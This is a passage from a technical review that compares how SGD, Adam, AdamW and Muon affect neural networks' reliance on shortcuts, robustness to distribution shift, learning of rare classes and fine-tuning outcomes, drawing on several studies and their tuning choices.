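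The ten best Adam models by test accuracy averaged 52.39%, and the ten best RMSProp models averaged 52.82%. These averages are close to chance, as the overfitting account predicts, but they are also consistent with networks using a mixture of features. A network that followed the shape in 56% of images and the colour in the rest would also score about 52%.

Validation accuracy can distinguish between these two possibilities. A network that guesses on new images would score about 50% on validation data, while one that mixes shape and colour would score about 85%. Naganuma and colleagues report that validation accuracy did not change while Adam's test accuracy rose, which suggests that the networks moved from colour towards shape. However, when they compared early-stopped and fully trained models, they found that further training lowered validation accuracy, which suggests some memorisation.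 Both processes probably contribute. The study did not measure decoded accuracy, which would help to show how much each network had learned about the digits.

Adam's advantage also depends on the network. With ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the best model scored 33.50% with momentum SGD and 31.47% with Adam. The top ten models by test accuracy averaged 28.93% with momentum SGD and 29.84% with Adam. Neither optimiser is clearly better, and all of these scores are well below chance. If Adam generally learned a wider range of features, we would expect some benefit here too.

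Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, since Adam did better than SGD with the even larger ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR. There, the core feature always predicted the label, so learning it lowered the training loss on examples where the shortcut was wrong. In Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape is no more reliable than its colour in training, so learning shape as well as colour does little to lower the loss further.

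### The clash on CivilComments

On CivilComments, the ranking reverses between the two studies. The table sets the experiments side by side.

| | Fine-tuning study (Adam ahead) | Sweep (SGD ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Worst-group accuracy, SGD family | 43.72% (plain SGD) | 60.07% (Nesterov momentum) |
| Worst-group accuracy, Adam | 69.64% | 46.82% |
| Learning rates for the SGD family | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
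| Learning rates for Adam | 0.00001 and 0.00002 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Choice of model | Worst-group accuracy on validation data | Best score on test data |
| Result shown | Mean of four runs | Best of over 500 runs per optimiser |

The metric appears to be the same. Naganuma and colleagues also mention tenth-percentile accuracy in their main text, but their appendix lists that measure for Amazon-WILDS and worst-group accuracy for CivilComments.

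The two papers may use different groups. Both cite WILDS for the data, and Naganuma and colleagues refer to its eight demographic identities, but Vasudeva and colleagues mention gender, race and religion without saying exactly how they formed the groups. A different grouping could change the scores considerably, though it would probably shift both optimisers' scores in the same direction.

DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. Its size could lower the scores, but there is no obvious reason why it should do better with SGD when BERT does better with Adam. Neither study ran both networks, so we cannot rule out that the choice of network explains the difference.

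How the models were selected does not explain the reversal either. Naganuma and colleagues found SGD-family optimisers well ahead under all three selection criteria: by 13 points for the best model, 17 for the top ten on validation data and 21 in the highest band of in-distribution accuracy. Networks in that band had similar in-distribution accuracy, but Adam's did much worse on the worst group.

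That leaves the training settings as the most likely cause. Adam's best score in the sweep is 23 points below its score in the other study, even though Naganuma and colleagues had 554 runs to choose from and could look at the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues obtained their result with a learning rate of 0.00001, the bottom of the sweep's range. The sweep first drew learning rates uniformly from that range. If the scale was linear rather than logarithmic, only about one draw in a thousand would fall below 0.00002. The search then moved towards better settings, but it may never have explored learning rates this low well.

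In the other study, Vasudeva and colleagues tuned SGD less thoroughly than Adam. They used a single learning rate for SGD, with momentum either off or at 0.9, and reported the result without momentum. In the sweep, plain SGD reached 51.66% on the smaller network, while the two momentum methods reached 57.69% and 60.07%. Momentum SGD's lead over Adam in the sweep also depended on the learning-rate schedule. It was 10.9 points with the default schedule, which lowers the rate steadily, and 3.5 points with a constant rate.

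Each optimiser therefore did badly in the study that seems to have tuned it less well. If we compare each optimiser's higher score from the two studies, Adam leads by 69.64% to 60.07%. The comparison is unfair because BERT is the larger network and the groups may differ, but it makes the sweep's large lead for SGD hard to accept as a general result. The 26-point lead for Adam is doubtful for the same reason. A proper test would train the same network on the same groups, with a wide search for both optimisers.

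### Other comparisons and the type of network

Smaller studies of domain shift also give conflicting results. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), SGD beat Adam on PACS with every network tested. With Inception-ResNet, SGD's accuracy averaged 89.00% over the four domains and Adam's averaged 77.69%. When Adam used SGD's learning rate, its accuracy fell to 48.44%. The much smaller gap between the best models in the later sweep suggests that poor settings caused much of SGD's lead here.

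*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared Adam, the default optimiser in DomainBed, with SGD and several newer optimisers. Adam was rarely the best choice, and the best optimiser varied between datasets.

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports average accuracies of 76.7% for SGD and 77.0% for Adam on one image dataset after 5,000 training steps. Training for about three times as long raised SGD to 77.7% and left Adam at 77.0%. The gap was much larger on another dataset, where SGD reached 51.3% and Adam 63.6% after 5,000 steps. SGD often makes slower progress than Adam, so its lower accuracy after a fixed number of steps can reflect slow training rather than poor robustness.

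The type of network explains some of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, from random weights on ImageNet, tuning the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser. On images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, SGD was more accurate than Adam with ResNet-18 and less accurate with ViT-S. The same pattern appeared when they kept the trained networks fixed and fitted a linear classifier to new tasks, such as recognising flowers or cars.

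Several results above fit this pattern. SGD leads in most of the sweep's comparisons with ResNet-50, its lead on PACS almost disappears with a vision transformer, and Adam wins with BERT. The sweep's DistilBERT results do not fit, which is another reason to suspect that its search found poor settings for Adam. A difference that depends on the type of network is also hard to attribute to simplicity bias alone, since the data and their shortcuts stay the same.

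Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the networks' internal representations. For the vision transformer, the average across layers was 1.86 with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon. By this measure, SGD learned richer representations than Adam, yet Adam's network was more accurate on the distorted images. This does not contradict the decoded accuracies that Vasudeva and colleagues found on MNIST-CIFAR, because effective rank does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. It does show that a representation can be richer in one sense without being more robust.

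Muon had the highest average accuracy on the distorted images with both networks, although SGD was slightly better on blur and digital distortions with ResNet-18. These distortions leave the object and its background in place, so the results do not show whether networks trained with Muon rely less on shortcuts. In the sweep, momentum SGD scored 42.89% and Adam 42.06% on a similar test with small photographs, with error ranges of almost seven points.

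No comparison as large as the sweep appears to include AdamW or Muon and cover both subgroup datasets and new domains. Naganuma and colleagues tested AdamW only on Amazon-WILDS. In their three-run comparison, AdamW and momentum SGD both averaged 53.33%, and Adam averaged 52.67%.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares optimisers in adversarial training, which trains networks on inputs deliberately altered to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, a version of Muon was consistently more robust than AdamW and about as robust as SGD. SGD did best on ImageNet, but the paper attributes this partly to limited tuning of Muon. Resistance to deliberate alterations is a narrower property than robustness to new domains or rare groups, so these rankings may not carry over to those settings.

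## How tuning, model selection and retraining the last layer change the comparison

The conflicting results on CivilComments probably arose because each study tuned one of the optimisers poorly, and poor tuning may have affected other comparisons too. SGD and Adam each have a learning rate, a batch size, a strength of weight decay and a stopping point, and Adam also has the constant $\epsilon$, which controls how adaptive it is. Changing these settings can affect a network's reliance on shortcuts as much as changing the optimiser does.

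### When Adam becomes momentum SGD

When $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, it dominates the denominator of Adam's step:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\approx\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t .$$

Adam then uses the same divisor for every weight, so it no longer rescales them separately. Because $\hat m_t$ is an average of past gradients, the result is SGD with momentum, at a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$. The table shows the change for a first step with the earlier example gradient, (10, 0.1).

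| Optimiser | How many times as far the first weight moves as the second |
|---|---|
| Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | 1 |
| Adam, $\epsilon=1$ | 10 |
| Adam, $\epsilon=1000$ | 99 |
| SGD | 100 |

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than momentum SGD, because tuning could always select settings that make Adam imitate momentum SGD. They treat Adam with the default $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as two different optimisers.

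To test this, they repeated an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues had found that Adam generalised worse than SGD on CIFAR-10. Adam again did worse when they tuned only the initial learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had, but all the optimisers reached nearly the same test error when they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$. For Adam, they had narrowed the search to values of $\epsilon$ between $10^6$ and $10^{10}$, so the version that caught up was in effect momentum SGD. In a second setup, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to close the gap, with $\epsilon$ left at its original value.

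The best settings depend on the task. When Choi and colleagues searched values of $\epsilon$ between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ for a transformer language model, Adam reached their target in 60% as many steps as momentum SGD.

The argument that tuned Adam never does worse than SGD applies only to the measure used for tuning. Choi and colleagues tuned and tested on data from the same distribution. If we choose Adam's settings for their in-distribution accuracy, the network may still be less robust than one trained with SGD. The argument also doesn't show whether rescaling each weight's step is useful, since Adam can match SGD with settings that effectively remove the rescaling.

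Naganuma and colleagues therefore restricted $\epsilon$ to between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$ in their sweep of over 20,000 models. They wanted to compare adaptive with non-adaptive training, and an unlimited $\epsilon$ would have made the two harder to tell apart. This comparison is also more relevant to simplicity bias, because in the proofs Adam's behaviour comes from the rescaling.

Even $10^{-3}$ may be too large to keep Adam fully adaptive. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so if its gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.0002. Adam with $\epsilon=10^{-3}$ moves a weight with a steady gradient of 0.0002 about 8.5 times as far as one with a gradient of 0.00002, while SGD would move it ten times as far. Some of the sweep's Adam runs may therefore have behaved much like momentum SGD, which would make the two kinds of optimiser look more alike than they are.

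In a separate test, Naganuma and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ well above its default. Adam's out-of-distribution accuracy moved towards that of momentum SGD, which suggests that the rescaling itself partly caused Adam's lower accuracy.

### What each study tuned

Giving every optimiser the same search range is not necessarily fair. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can need very different values in different optimisers, so they chose a separate range for each. Naganuma and colleagues searched learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 for every optimiser in their main benchmarks. This range may miss good settings at both ends, because Adam often needs low rates and SGD high ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, Choi and colleagues settled on rates between 1 and 100 for plain SGD.

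Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the two optimisers to different degrees in different experiments.

| Experiment | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch on digits | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.001 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Initial learning rate 0.001 | Initial learning rate 0.0001 |
| Boolean task | Best of several learning rates | Best of several learning rates |
| Waterbirds, CelebA | One setting for each dataset, from earlier work | Two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay |
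| MultiNLI, CivilComments | One learning rate, with two momentum values and two strengths of weight decay | Two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay |

The Boolean result is the least affected, because both optimisers had a learning-rate search. The claim that Adam does better on Waterbirds and CelebA is the most affected, because Adam's leads there were within the error ranges and could have come from the extra settings tried for Adam.

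On the text datasets, each optimiser had four combinations of settings, but only Adam's varied the learning rate. This matters most for CivilComments, where SGD's average accuracy was also low. On MultiNLI, SGD's average accuracy was within two points of Adam's, so its learning rate was good enough for average accuracy, but a different rate might still have changed how much the network relied on negation words.

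The original MNIST-CIFAR comparison is limited because it used only one learning rate for SGD, and a low one. The later experiment with several rates supports Adam's lead in decoded accuracy, but the size of the original gap is less well supported.

### Large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies the learning rate directly. One of its datasets is a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 90% of the training images. In the test images, the digit is unrelated to the label, so a network that used only the digit would score about 10%.

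They trained ResNet-18 with SGD at a constant learning rate until it classified every training image correctly. Test accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5% across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25, and higher rates generally did better. Vasudeva and colleagues used the lowest of these rates for SGD on their two-class version. Their batches were about a third as large, which may have partly compensated for the low rate, but a higher rate might well have improved SGD's results.

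Other settings had similar effects. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy, in per cent, as each setting varied in further experiments with ResNet-18. In this version of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the digit in 97.5% of training images. The L2 penalty adds the squared weights to the loss, which for SGD is equivalent to weight decay.

| Setting varied | MNIST-CIFAR, ten classes | Coloured MNIST, ten classes |
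|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 24.3 to 47.5 | 72.3 to 92.2 |
| Batch size | 26.0 to 46.2 | 68.4 to 90.3 |
| Momentum | 25.9 to 46.4 | 68.4 to 91.2 |
| L2 penalty | 24.2 to 47.1 | 71.7 to 89.7 |
| L2 penalty, with a high learning rate | 46.9 to 48.3 | 92.2 to 94.3 |

The first three settings may work in similar ways. With momentum $\mu$, a gradient that keeps the same direction eventually produces steps $1/(1-\mu)$ times as large as they would be without momentum, so a momentum of 0.99 multiplies the effective learning rate by 100. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both make the steps noisier. The L2 penalty limits the size of the weights, and combining it with a high learning rate gave slightly better results than either alone.

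Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with Adam on Coloured MNIST. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CelebA with AdamW, at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. They describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual task, so we should not compare these scores with those of Vasudeva and colleagues. Still, a gap of half a point between two optimisers looks unimportant when changing the learning rate of one optimiser can move accuracy by about seven points.

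According to Barsbey and colleagues, large steps help because they make the weights and outputs grow quickly once a network has learned the shortcut. The network becomes very confident in the shortcut's answer, so the examples where that answer is wrong come to dominate the loss.

A two-class example shows how this can weaken the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 90% of examples, and each example's weight is, as before, the probability the network gives to the wrong answer.

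- At 90% confidence in the shortcut, the effects of the ordinary examples and the exceptions cancel, because $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. The exceptions supply 71% of the loss.
- At 99% confidence, the balance is $0.9\times0.01-0.1\times0.99=-0.09$, so training weakens the shortcut. The exceptions now supply 98% of the loss.

The core feature predicts the label in every example, so all the examples strengthen it. Their combined effect falls from 0.18 at 90% confidence to 0.108 at 99%. In this case, overconfidence therefore helps by reversing the growth of the shortcut, not by speeding up learning of the core feature. With small steps, a network can instead stay near 90% confidence and gradually memorise the exceptions.

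The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Across learning rates, test accuracy closely followed the peak share of the loss that came from the exceptions during training, but a higher learning rate could raise both without one causing the other. Measurements of individual neurons give the explanation some support. In a ResNet-18 trained at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to the digit's shape early in training still did so at the end, while many of those that responded mainly to colour had stopped doing so.

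The benefit of a high learning rate varies with the network and the data. On Coloured MNIST, the best rate beat the worst by about 3 points for a fully connected network and 31 points for ResNet-50. Shah and colleagues found no benefit from tuning the learning rate on their slab data, even when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time. The explanation also cannot apply when the shortcut predicts every training label, because the training data then contains no exceptions to the shortcut.

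These results affect both main benchmark comparisons. When a study uses one learning rate for SGD and one for Adam, part of the gap may come from the size of the steps. The sweep avoids this problem by trying many rates, but its upper limit of 0.01 excludes the high rates at which Barsbey and colleagues found SGD most robust. SGD still led on most tasks, and higher rates might have increased its lead. But most of the sweep's networks were pretrained, and such high rates can destroy useful features learned in pretraining.

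### Choosing the model and the stopping point

A search produces many models, and the rule for choosing among them can decide which optimiser wins. Suppose each optimiser produces two models with these accuracies:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, model A | 97% | 60% |
| SGD, model B | 94% | 75% |
| Adam, model A | 96% | 70% |
| Adam, model B | 93% | 72% |

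If we choose each optimiser's model by in-distribution accuracy, we pick the two A models, and Adam is 10 points more accurate than SGD on the worst group. If we choose by worst-group accuracy instead, we pick the two B models, and SGD is 3 points more accurate on that group.

The table gives real examples from the sweep. It lists the average out-of-distribution accuracy (%) of the ten best models, first for momentum SGD and then for Adam.

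| Task | Chosen on test data | Chosen on in-distribution validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, small network | 29.8 / 52.4 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-20 | 28.9 / 29.8 | 11.0 / 10.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 56.1 / 48.8 | 44.7 / 41.8 |
| Office-Home | 63.5 / 62.1 | 62.7 / 60.1 |

The change of rule removes Adam's lead on Coloured MNIST and shrinks SGD's lead on Terra Incognita from 7 points to 3, which is well within the error ranges. SGD's lead on Office-Home grows slightly.

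Selecting models on test data shows what an optimiser can achieve, but nobody can do this before the new data arrive. Selecting by in-distribution accuracy is always possible, but it favours models that use a shortcut when that shortcut is reliable in-distribution. Selecting by worst-group validation accuracy, as Vasudeva and colleagues did on their four benchmarks, guards against this but requires a group label for each validation example.

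How the model was selected probably had a large effect on Waterbirds accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues, who used this rule, reported worst-group accuracy with momentum SGD 12 points higher than Sagawa and colleagues, who trained until the network fitted every image. The selection rule may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is much larger than Adam's 1.5-point lead over SGD in the study by Vasudeva and colleagues.

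Naganuma and colleagues also compared early-stopped models with fully trained ones to check whether a fixed number of training steps put Adam at a disadvantage. On PACS and Office-Home, early stopping made little difference to Adam but prevented some loss of accuracy with SGD, so Adam's lower accuracy on these datasets is unlikely to result from training for too long.

The stopping point matters less for the Boolean task. With standard initial weights, training to the end instead of stopping at a matched loss left SGD's test accuracy almost unchanged and raised Adam's from 97.9% to 99.2%.

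### Retraining the last layer and group-robust training

Methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts provide a point of comparison for the optimiser's effect. The simplest is to retrain only the last layer on a smaller, group-balanced dataset, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

Vasudeva and colleagues also measured decoded accuracy this way, so their MNIST-CIFAR results allow a direct comparison. The table gives differences in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

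| Network and reliability of the digit | Gain from retraining, SGD | Gain from retraining, Adam | Adam's lead before retraining | Adam's lead after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 70 | 70 | 13 | 14 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 59 | 73 | 9 | 23 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 60 | 71 | 0 | 11 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 47 | 69 | 0 | 22 |

Retraining the last layer helps far more than switching from SGD to Adam. In every row, SGD with retraining beats Adam without it by at least 47 points. The optimiser still matters after retraining, because the new layer can use only what the rest of the network has learned. The best results come from combining Adam with retraining.

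Group-robust training changes the objective from the start. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves this objective with almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping.

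Sagawa and colleagues reported that group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Adam led SGD on the same datasets by 1.5, 0.6 and 12.8 points, so only its lead on MultiNLI reaches the low end of that range. The comparison somewhat favours group-robust training, because the baseline used by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training, scored lower on Waterbirds than SGD did in the study by Vasudeva and colleagues.

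Switching optimisers requires no group labels, whereas group-robust training requires them for the whole training set and retraining the last layer requires them only for a smaller dataset. But Vasudeva and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose their models for the four benchmarks, and anyone with those labels could also use them to retrain the last layer.

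## Evidence from language models, imbalanced data and fine-tuning

Most comparisons so far used image networks, which SGD and Adam both train well. On language models, SGD often reaches a much higher loss than Adam. A lower loss does not imply greater robustness, but one explanation for the gap is that the optimisers differ in which parts of the data they learn slowly.

### Rare words and step sizes

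A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in its vocabulary acts as a class, and some are far more common than others. Under Zipf's law, a standard approximation, the frequency of the $k$th most common word is proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token outside the 1,000 most common would then make up less than 0.01% of the text, but together these rarer tokens would make up about a third of it.

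In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance is a key reason for Adam's advantage. They trained a small version of GPT-2 and divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on every group.

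A simplified model from the paper shows why. Each class $k$ has its own weight $w_k$, which starts at 1 and should reach 0. The class adds $\pi_k w_k^2/2$ to the loss, where $\pi_k$ is its share of the data. GD multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$ at each step, whereas signGD subtracts $\eta$ from it regardless of $\pi_k$. The table uses a learning rate of 10 for GD and 0.01 for signGD.

| | Frequent class (10% of the data) | Rare class (0.01%) |
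|---|---|---|
| First GD step | 1 | 0.001 |
| GD steps to remove 99% of the error | 1 | about 4,600 |
| First signGD step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SignGD steps to remove 99% of the error | 99 | 99 |

Raising GD's learning rate does not fix its slow learning on rare classes, because above 20 the frequent class's weight overshoots further at every step. With only two classes, slow learning on the rare one would hardly affect the average loss, but text has so many rare classes that slow learning on them does affect it.

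Kunstner and colleagues also proved convergence rates for a classifier with one distinct input per class. Under gradient flow, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$. Under signGD with infinitely small steps, it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency $\pi_k$. They acknowledge that this setting favours signGD, because each class lines up with one coordinate.

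"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" tests whether imbalance causes the gap between Adam and gradient descent (GD) by adding about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, each with five images marked by a barcode in the corner. Adam made progress on the rare classes, which held half the data, but GD made almost none. SGD and Adam fitted a balanced subset of ImageNet about equally well, but SGD fell behind when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD. These experiments mostly measure training loss, although the GPT-2 model showed a similar pattern on validation data.

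### Small batches can close the gap

SGD can match Adam on imbalanced data when batches are small. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers. SGD with momentum roughly matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences, but fell further behind at 256 and 1,024. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD did slightly better than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

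Rare tokens appeared about equally often at both batch sizes. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on all frequency groups and worst on the rarest, as the imbalance account predicts. With small batches, SGD no longer had particular difficulty with rare tokens.

One reason for the large-batch gap is that, for a fixed amount of text, batches of 1,024 allow only a sixteenth as many steps as batches of 64. SGD improved greatly when it was allowed more steps, so it was slow rather than unable to learn. Adam needs fewer steps because larger batches make its steps more effective. If a weight has average gradient $g$, and the noise from a single example has standard deviation $\sigma$, signGD's average step at batch size $B$ is

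$$\eta\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac B2}\,\frac g\sigma\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For $g=\sigma/100$, the average step is 6% of a full step at a batch size of 64 and 25% at 1,024. SGD's average step is $\eta g$ at any batch size. It would need a higher learning rate to compensate, and that eventually makes training unstable.

This fits the earlier result that noise from small batches makes the steps of Muon and signGD more nearly proportional to the gradient. It also means a comparison of SGD and Adam at one batch size may be a poor guide to others. Srećković and colleagues measured performance on held-out text from the same source, so their results do not show which optimiser is more robust to distribution shift.

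### Rare classes and rare groups

Learning rare classes helps with one kind of shift, a change in group proportions. Suppose one class makes up 99% of the training data, and a classifier is right on 98% of that class and 40% of the other. Its average accuracy is 97.4%, but falls to 69% if the classes become equally common. Raising accuracy on the rare class to 80% would add only 0.4 points to the average at the training proportions, but 20 points if the classes were equally common.

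Ignoring a shortcut is a different problem from learning a rare class. The background-only classifier for Waterbirds has learned both classes equally well, but it misclassifies all images of waterbirds on land, which are a rare group within their class.

Adam's rescaling also works differently in the two cases. In the example with step sizes, each class has its own weight, so Adam can take larger steps for the rare class without affecting the frequent one. But waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water share the weights that link the background to the label. The two groups push those weights in opposite directions. The larger group usually determines the sign of the gradient, and dividing by the gradient's size cannot change that sign. Adam can still help the rare group by learning the bird's shape faster, since both groups push the weights for shape in the same direction.

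### Muon, Adam and SGD on imbalanced data

The October 2025 study by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues covers both rare classes and rare groups. Its theory is for a linear classifier trained with squared error, where each class is a Gaussian cluster and the cluster centres are perpendicular. If the centres are at distance $\mu$ from the origin and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, GD learns the component for class $c$ at rate $\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2$, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the data. Spectral gradient descent again learns all components at the same rate.

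One of the paper's examples has classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.125$. When GD has learned 90% of the most common class's component, it has learned 70% of the rarest class's component. At the corresponding point, the spectral method has learned all of the rarest class's component. Both methods end at the same solution, so the spectral method's advantage is temporary.

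A theorem in the paper shows that if one class is rare enough, the gap between GD's loss and the spectral method's loss on that class grows at least in proportion to time until the spectral method has fitted it. With ten classes and the same noise, the theorem's simplified form applies when the rarest class makes up at most 1% of the data.

The image classification experiments gave similar results. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones. Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than Signum or momentum descent with a fixed step length, particularly early in training, but all three were about equally accurate on the common classes. In small transformers trained on short stories, Muon learned both frequent and rare tokens faster than SGD and Adam.

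Sign-based methods do not always learn rare classes best. In an experiment with a linear classifier and 20 classes, spectral gradient descent with early stopping had higher class-balanced accuracy than signGD reached at any stopping point. SignGD may have done worse because the class centres pointed in random directions, whereas the theorem of Kunstner and colleagues assumes that each class lines up with a coordinate.

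The ranking changed on data with shortcuts. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and a ResNet-50 on CelebA. They searched extensively over settings for every optimiser and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. On MultiNLI, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD, and Adam did better still. On CelebA, Muon again beat SGD, and Adam was about level with Muon after longer fine-tuning. Average accuracy was similar for all the optimisers.

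The MultiNLI result strengthens the earlier finding that Adam beats SGD on this dataset, because the earlier comparison tried only one learning rate for SGD. It also shows that learning rare tokens faster doesn't guarantee better results on rare groups, since Muon outperformed Adam on the stories but not on MultiNLI.

Weighting the loss towards rare groups balances learning more strongly than Muon does but, unlike Muon, requires knowing how common each group is.

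### Fine-tuning vision models in 2022

Fine-tuning adds a complication because the network already carries the effects of the optimiser used in pretraining. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets with shifted test data, including Waterbirds, satellite images from a different region and period, and tissue slides from new hospitals. They tried six learning rates per optimiser and chose models by in-distribution validation accuracy.

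The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent, averaged over the datasets. CLIP is a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Average of all seven | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |

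AdamW's average lead over SGD was 4.0 points out of distribution but only 1.2 points in distribution (91.5% against 90.3%). The lead came mainly from vision transformers and ConvNeXt. In those networks, the first layer had much larger gradients than the others, so SGD changed it too much or changed the other layers too little. Freezing the first layer under SGD closed the gap, even though that layer contains less than 1% of the weights in a vision transformer. Freezing it under AdamW raised average accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.5%.

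Freezing one small layer let SGD catch up with AdamW, which is evidence that simplicity bias alone does not explain AdamW's advantage. If AdamW did better because it learned a wider range of features throughout the network, freezing that layer should not have closed the gap.

The vision transformers and ConvNeXt had been pretrained with AdamW, and the ResNets with SGD. Kumar and colleagues therefore pretrained a standard ResNet-50 with each optimiser, and did the same with a version whose first layer divides the image into patches, as a vision transformer does. The table gives each model's out-of-distribution accuracy (%) after fine-tuning with SGD, followed by its accuracy after fine-tuning with AdamW.

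| Pretraining | Average of five datasets | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 69.6 / 69.5 | 63.4 / 66.4 |
| AdamW | 66.0 / 67.3 | 56.9 / 65.6 |
| SGD, patches | 70.8 / 69.0 | 67.0 / 64.3 |
| AdamW, patches | 68.5 / 69.4 | 61.7 / 69.5 |

On networks pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW beat fine-tuning with SGD on Waterbirds by about 8 points. On networks pretrained with SGD, AdamW led by 3 points for one version of the network and trailed by 3 for the other. The average differences are too small to be conclusive. In a separate experiment with a smaller CLIP network, SGD's accuracy on Waterbirds had a 90% confidence interval of ±5 points over three runs.

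Part of Adam's lead over SGD when fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments could similarly come from using the same optimiser as in pretraining, since BERT's developers pretrained it with Adam.

### Matching the pretraining optimiser

In 2026, Qu and colleagues examined the same mismatch between Adam and Muon. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models, one with each optimiser, then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them.

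| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights were trained, both the Muon-pretrained and the Adam-pretrained model did better if fine-tuned with the same optimiser used in pretraining. LoRA reduced the drop in performance from switching optimisers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. Qu and colleagues attribute this reduction to the way LoRA limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values.

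A mismatch can also make a model forget more of what it learned in pretraining. This is poor robustness to shift if we treat the fine-tuning task as the training data and older tasks as the new data. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. The model scored 61.7% on a maths test when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its average accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon, so the model forgot more with Muon despite learning less of the new task.

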